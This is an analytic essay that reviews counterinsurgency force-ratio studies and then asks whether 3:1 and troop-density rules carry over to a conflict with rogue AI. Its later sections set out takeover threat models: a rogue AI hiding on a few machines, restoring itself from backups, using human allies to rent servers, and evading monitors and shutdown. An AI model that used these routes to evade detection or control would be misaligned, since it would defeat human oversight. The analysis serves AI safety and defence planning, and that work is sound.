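In a single war, troop numbers change together with tactics, alliances and much else, so researchers have also compared many wars. When officials took up Quinlivan's figure, hardly anyone could do this, because the academic databases of civil wars lacked detailed troop numbers. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II*, the urgency of the war in Iraq led governments to pay for better data.

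By 2015 seven statistical studies had appeared. Andrew Hossack did one for the British Ministry of Defence, and Martin Libicki did another at RAND. Two came from the US Army's Center for Army Analysis, one by Steven Goode and one by Justine Blaho and Lisa Kaiser. Kneece and colleagues wrote the IDA study. Jeffrey Friedman published his as a doctoral student at Harvard. Christopher Lawrence began his research for the Dupuy Institute in 2004 and published it as a book in 2015.

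| Study | Wars analysed | Measure of manpower | What counted as success | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossack, 2007 | 34 | Troops per insurgent, median year | Military success | 47% chance at 10:1, 77% at 100:1 |
| Libicki, 2008 | 89 | Troops per insurgent | Insurgents do not win | Higher ratios help, but not strongly |
| Blaho and Kaiser, 2009 | 74 | Troops per insurgent and per inhabitant | A win, with indecisive wars left out | Troops per insurgent matter, troop density does not |
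| Goode, 2009 | 42 | Troops per 1,000 people | Violence stops rising and falls | At least 2.8 per 1,000, and more as violence rises |
| IDA, 2010 | 41 | Troops per 1,000 in the area of operations, peak year | No military defeat | 50% chance at 16 per 1,000, 75% at 40 |
| Friedman, 2011 | 171 | Several | Outcomes from an academic dataset | Density in the area of operations helps a little, with no threshold |
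| Lawrence, 2015 | 83 | Troops per insurgent and per inhabitant | Government victory | Troops per insurgent matter against popular insurgencies, density does not |

The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* concludes that all seven studies associate larger forces with better outcomes but disagree about how to measure the force and how much it matters. *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency IV* explains that the institute's researchers compiled the data behind four of the studies (Lawrence's, IDA's and both of the Army's). The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than seven independent studies would provide.

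### Counterinsurgents per insurgent

Hossack, Libicki, Blaho and Kaiser, and Lawrence all found that governments with more troops per insurgent won more often, even though veterans of Malaya had dismissed this "tie-down ratio" and FM 3-24 had moved away from it.

Hossack found that the ratio of troops to insurgents had a modest effect. Each tenfold increase in the ratio raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points, so doubling it from 10:1 to 20:1 would add about nine points. A government with 50,000 troops facing 5,000 insurgents would need another 50,000 troops to raise its chance of success from 47% to 56%.

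Lawrence found a much stronger effect. Governments nearly always won when they outnumbered the insurgents by more than 10:1, and at 2:1 or less the odds greatly favoured the insurgents. He also sorted the wars by what motivated the insurgents, and found that the ratio had little effect when an insurgency had a limited political or ideological base. Against broadly popular insurgencies, governments lost every war at 5:1 or less, lost half of those between 6:1 and 10:1, and won three-quarters of those at 10:1 or more. This is the best support the old 10:1 rule has received, although it makes 10:1 a requirement only against broadly popular insurgencies.

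Some of the gap between Hossack's 47% at 10:1 and Lawrence's near-certainty above it probably comes from how they defined success. Hossack counted a military victory only if the government ended with an effective monopoly on the capacity to resume violence. Many governments never achieve that, even after the insurgents have given up most of what they were fighting for. Hossack also took each side's median strength over the years of a war, while most other analysts used the highest annual totals.

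Army analysts Blaho and Kaiser found a smaller effect than Hossack did. They tested 34 variables and found 11 that were significantly related to the outcome, including the tie-down ratio in the peak year but not troop density. They accepted a 10% chance of a false positive for each variable, so three or four of the 34 would probably have passed even if none had a real effect.

Goode, like Kneece and colleagues, rejected the tie-down ratio as a measure, arguing that nobody knows how many insurgents there were. Kneece and colleagues tested it anyway. It narrowly missed statistical significance as a predictor of outright wins and clearly missed it as a predictor of avoiding defeat. For half the wars in both the British and American databases, the two estimates of insurgent strength differ by a factor of two. It is also unclear whom to count, since an insurgency may include full-time fighters,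 women who smuggle supplies and a teenager paid to bury a bomb or two. Lawrence replies that the figures are probably wrong by about 50% in either direction, and that random errors of this size do not change his results much. This is a good answer, but only for random errors, which usually hide a relationship and seldom create one.

It does not account for changes in the ratio caused by the course of the war. When insurgents are close to winning, people join them and government soldiers desert, so the ratio falls because the government is losing. A record of governments losing every war at 5:1 or less may therefore partly reflect governments that were already near defeat, and a planner cannot assume that 6:1 at the start would have saved them. Lawrence himself has called for research on conditions before insurgencies begin and in their early stages.

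Goode asked how many troops it takes to stop a given level of violence from rising and then reduce it. His minimum of 2.8 per 1,000 people is far below 20, but a government must add troops to that minimum as violence increases. The minimum is close to Quinlivan's figure of 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people in the United States, which is about what one would expect for a country with very little insurgent violence.

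### IDA's 41 wars

Kneece and colleagues started with the Center for Army Analysis's database of 102 conflicts since 1945. They kept the conflicts that had adequate troop figures and that an academic dataset classed as insurgencies. They left out the war in Western Sahara, where a very small population gave a density of 655 troops per 1,000 people, and added the Soviet suppression of Hungary in 1956. For each of the resulting 41 wars, they divided the government side's peak strength by the population of the area of operations. They scored each war as a win, a loss or indecisive, and counted both wins and indecisive wars as successes.

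They then fitted a logistic regression, the method Yigit used for battles. If D is the number of troops per 1,000 people, their equation is:

- z = −0.766 + 0.047 × D
- chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The odds of success double with every 15 additional troops per 1,000 people. The equation gives a 50% chance of success at 16 per 1,000, 54% at 20, 75% at 40 and 83% at 50. (The study's text gives 80% for 50 per 1,000, which is slightly too low.) Kneece and colleagues took this to support a minimum of 20 per 1,000, but they rejected FM 3-24's implied upper figure of 25 and suggested that a government may need 40 to 50 for high confidence of success.

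They supported this recommendation with simple counts that contradict each other. They put 25 wars above 20 troops per 1,000 people and 17 below, for a total of 42, and report four losses among the 25. Elsewhere they say that half of the eight wars between 20 and 40 were successes, as were 15 of the 18 at 40 or more, which would mean seven losses in 26 wars.

The appendix lists every war's density and score, so anyone can redo the count. In the table below, the fifth column counts five wars as losses that IDA scored as indecisive but most other researchers scored as government defeats. The last column shows the average chance the equation gives for the wars in each row.

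| Troops per 1,000 in area of operations | Wars | Outright wins | Not lost | Not lost, if five disputed wars are losses | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 16 | 5 (31%) | 6 (38%) | 6 (38%) | 44% |
| 20 to 40 | 9 | 5 (56%) | 8 (89%) | 5 (56%) | 67% |
| Over 40 | 16 | 8 (50%) | 13 (81%) | 11 (69%) | 90% |

Governments with between 20 and 40 troops per 1,000 people avoided defeat in eight of nine wars, not in half of them as Kneece and colleagues report. The mistake probably arose because they required an outright win in this group but only the avoidance of defeat in the group with 40 or more. A bar chart in their study puts Portugal's war in Angola at 47 per 1,000, although the appendix gives 32, and rounds Colombia's 39.9 up to 40. With those changes, the top group has 18 wars and the government avoided defeat in 15 of them, as the study reports. Those changes also leave seven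 wars between 20 and 40, four of them outright wins. The study also counts four successes in that group, but out of eight wars.

The recount removes one of their two reasons for preferring 40 troops per 1,000 people to 20. By their own definition of success, governments with more than 40 did no better than those with 20 to 40, though the lower group has nine wars, so this could easily be chance. Their other reason is a logistic equation, which assumes that the success rate always rises with the force ratio. It predicts a 90% success rate for the wars above 40, but the actual rate was 81%.

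### Which people and which outcomes count

Kneece and colleagues knew of no other study that had found a significant relationship between troop density and outcome, although Goode reported one from the same database at about the same time. They explained that their result differed from most because they had counted only people in the area of operations, treated indecisive wars as successes, and classed several wars as indecisive that others called defeats. If they changed any of these choices, the result was no longer statistically significant. Their appendix shows how much each choice matters.

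| Population used | What counts as success | Under 20 per 1,000 | 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of operations | Not lost | 6 of 16 (38%) | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| Area of operations | Not lost, with five disputed wars as losses | 6 of 16 (38%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| Area of operations | Outright win | 5 of 16 (31%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Whole country | Not lost | 16 of 27 (59%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
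| Whole country | Outright win | 13 of 27 (48%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Under IDA's definitions of population and success, governments with 20 or more troops per 1,000 people avoided defeat more than twice as often as the others. When the ratio is calculated from national populations and only outright wins count as success, governments above that threshold did worse than the others. Every row of the table uses the same wars and troop numbers, so the results differ only because of these definitions.

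The five disputed wars are France's in Algeria, Portugal's in Angola and Mozambique, Indonesia's in East Timor, and the American war in Vietnam. All had more than 30 troops per 1,000 people in the area of operations. Kneece and colleagues argued that the insurgents won none of these wars militarily, and that the government side gave up each time for political reasons, such as the fall of the dictatorship in Lisbon in 1974. That distinction makes some sense for a planner who wants to know what troops can achieve. But insurgents often aim to wear the other side down until it decides to leave. If they succeed, calling the war indecisive omits the outcome the government most needs to predict.

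The scores are also hard to reconcile. Britain gave Cyprus independence, and IDA recorded a win because the insurgents had wanted union with Greece. France gave Algeria, Tunisia and Morocco independence, but IDA scored Algeria as indecisive and the other two as losses, even though the insurgents did not take power in either. Cyprus had 101 troops per 1,000 people, Algeria 57, Tunisia 14 and Morocco 13. If Tunisia and Morocco were also scored as indecisive, governments with fewer than 20 troops per 1,000 people would have avoided defeat in eight of 16 wars, not six.

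Other researchers have the same difficulty. Kneece and colleagues compared how five research groups had scored 36 wars and found that all five agreed on only 11. On another 12, only one group differed from the rest, and the groups were split on the remaining 13. In a sample of 41, scoring a few cases differently can make a result appear or disappear.

The case for using the area of operations seems stronger, since soldiers in a quiet province do little for people in a violent one. But this adjustment creates a problem because the largest increases in troop density were all in wars that governments did not lose. It at least tripled the density in ten of those 27 wars, and in Dhofar, a province of Oman, it raised the density from 15 to 270. In the 14 wars that governments lost, it never did much more than double the density, and in seven of them it made no difference because the whole country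 counted as the area of operations.

A high troop density in the area of operations is partly a sign that the insurgency stayed small or local. Such insurgencies are easier to defeat whatever the size of the army, and the fighting may not have spread because the government was already winning. In the equation, all of this counts as an effect of the troops. A fairer test would use the area that the insurgents threatened in the first year or two, before the government's success or failure had changed it.

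Analysts also have to decide where an area of operations ends. Kneece and colleagues subtracted the Malay majority in Malaya and the Protestant majority in Northern Ireland because they considered these groups effectively immune to the insurgents. This doubles the force density in both wars. But many of those people lived alongside the rest of the population, and the security forces had to protect them too. A planner using the equation would have to make the same subtraction before the war started.

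The troop figures differ between tables in the same study. The appendix lists 550,000 troops for Peru and a density of 43, while another table lists a density of 12, which implies about 150,000 troops. For Vietnam, the two tables list densities of 91 and 63.

### Friedman's 171 campaigns

Friedman's study is the best check on IDA's, because it also measures troop density in the area of operations but covers four times as many wars. Friedman used 171 of the 173 cases in Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson's dataset of insurgencies since the First World War. He consulted 400 additional sources to find out how many foreign and local troops fought on the government side, how many insurgents there were, and how large and populous the area of operations was.

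Friedman found that the number of troops per inhabitant in the area of operations (troop density) was the only measure consistently associated with government success. The tie-down ratio was significant only when Friedman controlled for other factors. Neither the total number of troops nor the number per unit of area, which T. E. Lawrence used in his calculation for Arabia, was related to the outcome. These results support FM 3-24's preference for counting inhabitants but conflict with those of Christopher Lawrence, who found the tie-down ratio useful and density useless.

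However, density had only a small effect. In Friedman's model, going from 5 to 80 troops per 1,000 people raised the chance of success by less than 15 percentage points. A government with 80 per 1,000 was less than twice as likely to succeed as one with about 8. He found no discernible support for the benchmark of 20 per 1,000 or for any other.

In IDA's equation, the same increase from 5 to 80 raises the chance of success by 58 points, from 37% to 95%. Both studies used the population of the area of operations, so the choice of population cannot explain the difference. The definition of success may explain a good part of it. In Lyall and Wilson's dataset, a government wins only if it destroys the insurgency militarily or ends the war without making political concessions, and a settlement in which both sides give up some of their aims is a draw. When Kneece and colleagues looked only at outright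 wins in IDA's data, density had no significant effect there either (p = 0.25, compared with 0.01 for avoiding defeat).

IDA's estimate is also imprecise. Its p-value is between 1% and 2%, so the 95% margin of error for the slope extends down to a gain of only 14 to 20 percentage points between 5 and 80 troops per 1,000 people, which is close to Friedman's result. Friedman's figure is probably the better one to use, because his sample is larger and does not depend on the rescoring of five wars. IDA also included only wars for which troop figures were available, and Kneece and colleagues warned that these might not be representative.

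The two studies agree even more closely on whether there is a threshold. Friedman denied that anything special happens at 20 troops per 1,000 people, and IDA's curve rises steadily through that point, from a 48% chance of success at 15 to 54% at 20 and 60% at 25. Kneece and colleagues described 20 as a minimum because they thought a government should accept no less than roughly even odds. A government willing to accept a 40% chance could use the same equation to justify a minimum of eight.

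In the raw counts, the share of governments that avoided defeat jumps from 38% below 20 troops per 1,000 people to 89% between 20 and 40. But the data include no wars between 17 and 22 per 1,000, and three of the eight successes between 20 and 40 (Angola, Mozambique and East Timor) count as successes only under IDA's disputed scoring. If all five disputed wars in the data are scored as losses, the rates are 38% below 20, 56% between 20 and 40, and 69% above 40, which looks like a gradual trend rather than a threshold.

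### Harder wars get more troops

Friedman's small effect could hide a large benefit from extra troops, because governments send more of them to wars that are going badly. To see how this selection effect works, suppose there are 50 easy wars and 50 hard ones, and that a large force raises the chance of success from 60% to 80% in an easy war and from 30% to 50% in a hard one. If governments send large forces to 40 of the hard wars and 10 of the easy ones, they will on average win 28 of the 50 wars they fight with large forces and 27 of the 50 they fight with small ones. A statistician who could not tell easy wars from hard ones would see a difference of two percentage points instead of 20.

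The effect of foreign troops in IDA's data may reflect the kinds of wars they fought in. Governments were significantly less likely to avoid defeat when a developed country supplied much of the force. Kneece and colleagues inferred that a largely Western force needs a higher density than an equally capable local one to have the same chance of avoiding defeat. They suggested that foreigners face cultural barriers and look like occupiers. But they also pointed out that developed countries tend to send combat troops only after other help has failed, so they join wars that are already going badly. Colonial or invading powers also fought eight of the 14 wars that IDA scored as losses. Seven of those eight were European colonial wars between 1945 and 1974, when European powers were giving up their colonies anyway.

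Other distortions make troops look more useful than they are. One is the adjustment for the area of operations. Another is the use of peak strength, because a government that survives for decades has more time to reach a high peak. Colombia's came in 2006, 42 years after the war began, whereas the Cuban government fell after only three years. Rich and determined governments can also afford both more troops and better intelligence, pay and equipment. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say whether the true benefit of troops is larger or smaller than Friedman's estimate.

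The tie-down ratio partly corrects for this, because dividing by the number of insurgents takes some account of how hard the war is. That may be why several studies found an effect for the tie-down ratio but no effect for troop density across a whole country. But using the ratio brings back the problem that the number of insurgents depends on who is winning.

Comparing places and months within one war avoids many of these difficulties. In December 2009 IDA held a seminar for five research organisations whose results conflicted, and the participants recommended that future studies make such comparisons instead of looking for single variables that explain insurgencies worldwide. The IDA study makes a small comparison of this kind in Iraq. Attacks rose in Ramadi, which had 7 troops and police per 1,000 people, and fell by 54% in Tal Afar, which had 29. Kneece and colleagues took this as further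 evidence that a force needs more than 20 per 1,000, but attacks fell most, by over 70%, in Al Qaim, which had 16.

### How planners used the results, and later work

The Pentagon had asked IDA to estimate how many troops stability operations might require in 54 countries. For these estimates, Kneece and colleagues mainly used a second method, fitting a straight line to 30 operations that had not ended in defeat. For all but the smallest countries, the line gives 48,000 troops plus 22 for every 1,000 people in the area of operations. The table compares the methods for an area with 10 million inhabitants.

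| Method | Troops and police required |
|---|---|
| Logistic equation, 50% chance | About 163,000 |
| Straight line | About 270,000 |
| Logistic equation, 75% chance | About 397,000 |

The straight line leaves out every defeat, so it shows how many troops surviving governments had, including any they did not need. Kneece and colleagues admitted it was less rigorous than the logistic equation and chose it partly because its results seemed more reasonable. They assumed foreigners would supply 40% of the force, or about 108,000 troops in this example. They judged 11 of the 54 countries would be a problem for the United States, which had been sustaining about 200,000 troops for Iraq and Afghanistan. Like Quinlivan's, this conclusion is fairly safe for the most populous countries, where even the lowest estimate is more troops than could be supplied. For a medium-sized country, the choice of method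 can decide whether an intervention looks possible.

Later work has mostly divided the same wars more finely. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* classifies IDA's cases by the government's strategy and whether it was fighting at home or abroad. It concludes that expeditionary campaigns need a higher troop density than domestic ones, and that protecting or coercing the population takes more troops than hunting insurgents. Among expeditionary campaigns, those that tried to win over the population needed fewer troops than those that relied on coercion. These conclusions are plausible, but two settings and three strategies split 41 wars into six groups of about seven each on average. All six groups also rely on IDA's disputed scores and adjusted populations.

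No study since 2020 appears to have displaced the estimates of IDA, Friedman and Lawrence, but events have added to the record. The Afghan government, which had about 7.5 soldiers and police per 1,000 people on paper, collapsed in 2021, a clear defeat. IDA's equation gives a force of that density a 40% chance of avoiding defeat, so this loss is unsurprising and hardly changes the curve. Colombia, which IDA scored as a win in 2010, signed a peace agreement with its largest guerrilla group in 2016 that guaranteed the group's new political party seats in congress. By Lyall and Wilson's definition, such a concession would change the outcome from a win to a draw.

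## Can a 3:1 ratio be applied to a fight with rogue AI?

The records behind both rules describe fights between people. For a fight with rogue AI there are only arguments, models and scenarios, some of which treat the outcome as depending on numbers. None of them appears to apply the 3:1 rule, so anyone who does must infer from how it works on land. Whether that inference is reasonable depends on which side is attacking, what one counts, and what each side can lose.

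### Published arguments about numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky assumed an AI system no more capable than a skilled person working remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that whoever trained the first one could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware. He concluded that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

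His comparison puts every AI system on the same side because he wanted to show what would happen if they all coordinated against humanity. If most of them stay under human control, most of the copies count on the human side.

Paul Christiano (2019) considered that more hopeful case in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He assumed that for any strategy an AI with its own goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that gains about as much. If so, people with 99% of the world's resources could divide into 99 groups, each as well equipped as the rogue AI and able to gain about as much influence. A majority of any size would tend to remain a majority, so 3:1 would not be a special threshold.

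Christiano meant this as a premise for further argument and listed ways it could fail. Wei Dai replied that people make mistakes about their own interests, and that an AI which defers to them will repeat those mistakes. People may also not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Some strategies are useless to them because of how people differ from AI. For example, an engineered pandemic could kill people without harming software. The 99 groups also cannot respond to an opponent they do not know exists.

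A cruder version of the hopeful argument is common online. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) sums it up with a line from an imagined exchange, "My good AI will take down your rogue AI". He says the dispute depends on whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, doubts that the conflict would be "a numbers game". It describes an exercise in Washington in which an AI openly went rogue and the players shut down AI servers around the world. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost. They had nearly all the hardware but had switched off every AI system that might have helped them. The exercise is weak evidence about what would really happen, because its result came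 from the players' judgement of what a superintelligent AI could do. But it shows why a side's share of hardware can be a poor measure of its strength.

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* comes closest to naming a threshold. It simulates how the uncooperative share of AI labour might change over time and treats 10% as high risk, which is a ratio of 9:1 in favour of cooperative AI. EleutherAI calls the 10% figure somewhat arbitrary, and it is a warning level for policy, not an estimate of the odds at which people would lose a fight.

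### Which side is attacking

Under the 3:1 rule, the defender has the advantage. People and the AI systems they still control would be the defenders when protecting a bank or a power grid from rogue AI, but the attackers when trying to remove it from hardware it already holds.

Suppose the 3:1 rule applied literally to compute share, the fraction of available computing power that a side can use. Rogue AI would need three times the human side's computing power to break into its systems, so people could protect them with a share of just over 25%. To evict rogue AI from its own systems, people would need 75%. Between these shares, neither side could dislodge the other. Because defense requires a ratio of only about 1:3, saying that people need 3:1 without specifying the task could overstate the requirement by a factor of nine. With a break-even ratio of 1.5:1, which is closer to what the battle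 records suggest, the range of stalemate narrows to between 40% and 60%.

The defender's advantage on land also may not carry over to software. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have the advantage against critical infrastructure. Operators often leave software unpatched for years, because the system cannot stop running or the developer has gone out of business. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that they overlooked.

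The same weakness could help people evict rogue AI, since a machine that was easy for rogue AI to enter may be easy to enter again. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) discusses two tools that would work this way. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find rogue AI on infected machines and remove it. Vermeer considers both speculative and points out that the vermin would fail if rogue AI had already patched the machines it controlled.

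People can also cut the power to a server. This works at any force ratio if they know which server to switch off and have the authority to do it. Karnofsky thought rogue AI could get around this by having human allies rent property and servers, or by appearing to do its normal work on a company's machines.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the offence-defence balance favours is probably not very useful, because the term can refer to stability, damage, difficulty or efficiency, and the goal is to shift the balance towards defence either way. This is good advice for choosing which technologies to develop, but someone deciding how much computing power is enough to protect a particular system needs to know how large the defender's advantage is for that system.

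### Chips, copies and capability

A 75% compute share is a ratio of 3:1 in chips, but the ratio in capability could be very different. Most of the world's chips are already in use. If people hold 75 of every 100 chips and need 60 of them to keep hospitals, banks and factories running, they have 15 left against rogue AI's 25, a ratio of 0.6:1. Similarly, the American umpires' manual of 1944 gave no points to weapons that could not fire.

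Rogue AI's chips may also be less useful than their total computing power suggests. Vermeer expects that rogue AI would have to scrounge for computing power on scattered devices, while hunter/killer AI could have entire data centres. Large models run best on many chips with fast connections between them, so a million hijacked laptops are a poor substitute for a data centre with the same total computing power. Vermeer adds that the human side's advantage would matter only if an AI's capability depends on how much computing power it has.

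The relative quality of the two sides' models also matters, and it would depend on where rogue AI comes from. If it starts as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, people should have somewhat better models to use against it, because the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. If it starts as a leading company's newest unreleased model, people may have only an older model, or other copies of the same one that they can no longer trust.

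Suppose that whichever side has the better model can do the same work with half the computing power. If people have a 3:1 advantage in computing power, it is then worth 6:1 if they have the better model and 1.5:1 if rogue AI does, a fourfold difference with no change in either side's share of computing power.

Even a large lead may not help with some tasks. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a much better model for predicting protein structures, which may still not easily find cures for toxins designed with the help of a somewhat weaker model. The paper also points out that in a field where AI is approaching the best possible performance, the leader has little or no lead left.

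Keeping its AI under control may make the human side less effective. Vermeer worries that a hunter/killer AI with guardrails might be unable to compete with an opponent that has none. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* suggests that people might lose if their AI systems only carried out simple orders while rogue AI acted at superhuman speed. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, two companies adopt a more efficient form of reasoning that people cannot read, while a third keeps its models' reasoning readable so that it can monitor them. Rogue AI would also be handicapped, because staying hidden would take time and computing power.

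Counting copies instead of chips does not solve the problem. Suppose the same chips can run 100 copies of a large model or 1,000 copies of a small one, and each large copy is ten times as effective. Multiplying copies by effectiveness gives both forces the same total. But under Lanchester's square law, which multiplies effectiveness by the square of numbers, the small copies are ten times as strong. If the task is to find a flaw that only the large model can find, the small copies are useless, however many there are.

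### Why the same ratio can give different results

A rule like 3:1 implicitly assumes that only the ratio matters. If $3 million spent on attack is just enough to beat $1 million spent on defence, $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that this assumption is often false. They mention 3:1 as a rule of thumb for ground invasions and examine what happens as both sides increase their forces together.

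In one model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several points, but only a limited number of troops fit at each. Suppose there are ten points with room for 1,000 attackers each, and each defender can stop two attackers. If each side has 1,000 troops, the defender has to spread out, with 100 at each point. The attacker sends everyone to one point, loses 200 and gets 800 through. If each side has 5,000, the defender has 500 at each point, enough to stop the 1,000 attackers who fit there. Nobody gets through, even though the overall ratio is still 1:1.

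They found the same pattern in the search for software flaws. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it first. In their model, each side searches independently and finds a random set of flaws. The table applies the model to a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws left to an attacker with equal effort | Usable flaws left to an attacker with a third of the effort |
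|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 7 |
| 60 | 24 | 8 |
| 90 | 9 | 3 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.3 |

A defender with a 3:1 advantage who finds 60 flaws leaves the attacker about eight, while a defender with no advantage who finds 99 leaves only one. Doubling both sides' efforts helps the attacker slightly when the defender starts out finding 30 flaws, but near the bottom of the table any further effort helps the defender.

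If rogue AI is a copy of a model that people also use, the two sides would probably find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender. But they assume that finding a flaw is enough to fix it and that no new flaws appear during the search. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes slow patching, which would leave many known flaws open to attack.

The attacker can also keep gaining as both sides commit more. In a simple model of missile defence that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, the defender fires a fixed number of interceptors at each missile. With three interceptors per missile, each with a 50% chance of a hit, one missile in eight gets through on average. At that same 3:1 ratio, ten missiles get through if the attacker fires 80, and 100 get through if it fires 800. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought drone swarms might follow either pattern, depending on whether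 defending drones could fill the air around a target.

Speed may matter more than numbers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models the chance that at least one of many attacks succeeds, and finds that small changes in the relative speed of attack and defence have the same effect as very large changes in the number of attacks. For example, suppose an attacker has to get past ten defences in a row undetected, with a 50% chance at each. About one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If slower detection raises the chance at each defence to 60%, about one attempt in 165 succeeds, which helps the attacker as much as making six times as many attempts. According to the paper, it is hard to predict whether AI will speed up attack or defence more.

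### What each side can lose

Lanchester's equations treat losses as permanent, but a deleted copy of an AI model is gone only until another copy starts, which takes a stored file and an available machine. The number of copies destroyed is therefore a poor measure of progress, and a ratio based on break-even losses has little meaning when either side can replace its losses within minutes.

Rogue AI could suffer longer-lasting losses, such as access to hardware, stolen passwords, money, human helpers, or its knowledge of a flaw that nobody else had found. Hardware also differs from soldiers because the winner can use it. If people have 75 chips and rogue AI has 25, destroying five of rogue AI's chips raises the ratio from 3:1 to 3.75:1, while capturing them raises it to 4:1.

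The rate of removal matters more than the starting ratio in a fight against software that spreads. Suppose each infected machine lets rogue AI take over two more every day. The number of infected machines would then triple daily, so people have to clear more than two-thirds of them each day to bring the number down. This is true whether there are 100 infected machines or 100,000. More defenders help only if they increase the share that people can clear each day.

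Rogue AI also may not have a breaking point like an army's. In the Washington exercise, the AI needed only a few computers to carry on.

Vermeer finds the same problem with the most drastic measures. Shutting down the internet might contain rogue AI but would not remove it. Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground, but covering even a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 of them. If rogue AI then restored itself from backups, people would have crippled the power and communications they needed to fight it. People can also restore data and services from backups, but not lives, so an exchange ratio that compares deleted copies with human deaths would not show which side was winning.

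### A worked example

Davis's equation for the theatre ratio can still show how sensitive any answer is to its assumptions. Suppose that computing power behaves like soldiers under the square law, and that losses are permanent after all. Rogue AI attacks, and the front consists of all the systems that people have to protect. Because rogue AI is hidden, nobody can counterattack, so it does not need to hold anything elsewhere. If both sides keep the same fraction of their strength in reserve, the equation reduces to:

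F = √(k × s)

F is the force ratio at which rogue AI breaks even. k is the defender's advantage, or how many times as effective a unit of defending computing power is as a unit of attacking computing power. s is the share of the front that rogue AI attacks, with the defenders spread evenly along the whole front. Davis noted that even in his ordinary cases, the break-even ratio rises roughly with the square root of s when k is large.

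If rogue AI attacks 5% of the front and the defenders have the ninefold advantage behind the 3:1 rule, F is √0.45, or 0.67. Rogue AI then breaks even with two-thirds of the defenders' strength, so the defenders need more than 1.5:1. If the defenders have no advantage, F is √0.05, or 0.22, and they need about 4.5:1. These ratios correspond to the defenders having 60% and 82% of the compute.

For example, suppose people protect 100 systems with 100 units of computing power each. Rogue AI has 6,700 units and sends 1,340 against each of five systems. Because of the defenders' ninefold advantage, it at first loses two units for every three it destroys, so both sides lose the same fraction of their totals. Its losses then slow as the defenders in those systems dwindle. If no help comes, it overruns all five systems, losing about 170 units to the defenders' 500. The defenders still have 95% of their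 strength, but the defeat is serious if one of the five systems controls a national power grid.

The table gives the ratio the defenders would need for other values.

| Share of front attacked | Ninefold advantage | Fourfold advantage | No advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3:1 | 5:1 | 10:1 |
| 5% | 1.5:1 | 2.2:1 | 4.5:1 |
| 20% | 0.75:1 | 1.1:1 | 2.2:1 |
| 100% | 0.33:1 | 0.5:1 | 1:1 |

The answers differ by a factor of 30, and nobody has measured either input for a conflict with rogue AI, so none of them is an estimate of what people would need. The true figure could lie outside the table. For example, if each defending unit is worth only a quarter of an attacking one, the defenders need about 9:1 against an attack on 5% of the front.

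The table's ratios also apply only if nobody comes to help the systems under attack. If the defenders notice the attack in time and move half of their strength there, they need only about 0.5:1 with the ninefold advantage and 1.4:1 with none. Responding that quickly helps as much as tripling their computing power. An AI agent can start work in another data centre far sooner than a division can move to another sector, but its owners first need permission. A bank under attack may hesitate to give another company's AI access to its systems, much as allied governments hesitate to send troops from their own part of the front.

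## Can troop density be applied to finding hidden rogue AI?

An advantage in computing power is of little use against an opponent nobody can find. If rogue AI is running on a few machines among many millions, searching for it is more like counterinsurgency than a battle between armies, because insurgents also hide among a much larger civilian population. AI seems to have no equivalent of the figure of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. Anyone working one out would first have to decide what corresponds to the inhabitants and the troops.

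### Counting the population and the searchers

The population could be servers, running agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) or user accounts. The troops could be human investigators, or monitoring systems that read what agents do and report anything suspicious. Suppose a company with 10,000 servers, 100,000 running agents and a million user accounts employs 200 investigators. It has 20 investigators per 1,000 servers, 2 per 1,000 agents or 0.2 per 1,000 accounts.

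Servers are the easiest to count because they have owners and use electricity, but one server can run many agents. One agent can also open many accounts. Investigators want to check the agents themselves, but the number of agents can double overnight, and nobody keeps a register of the models that people download and run themselves.

Monitoring systems are even harder to count than agents. One program can check a thousand agents briefly or ten closely, and its owner can start another copy within minutes. It makes more sense to measure how much the searchers cover. Let p be the chance that a search finds any one copy of a rogue AI. This is the share of hiding places searched, multiplied by the chance of recognising a copy in a place that has one. If n copies hide independently of each other:

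- chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n
- chance of finding all of them = p^n

| Chance of finding each copy | At least one of 10 | All 10 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | almost 100% | 99% | 90% |

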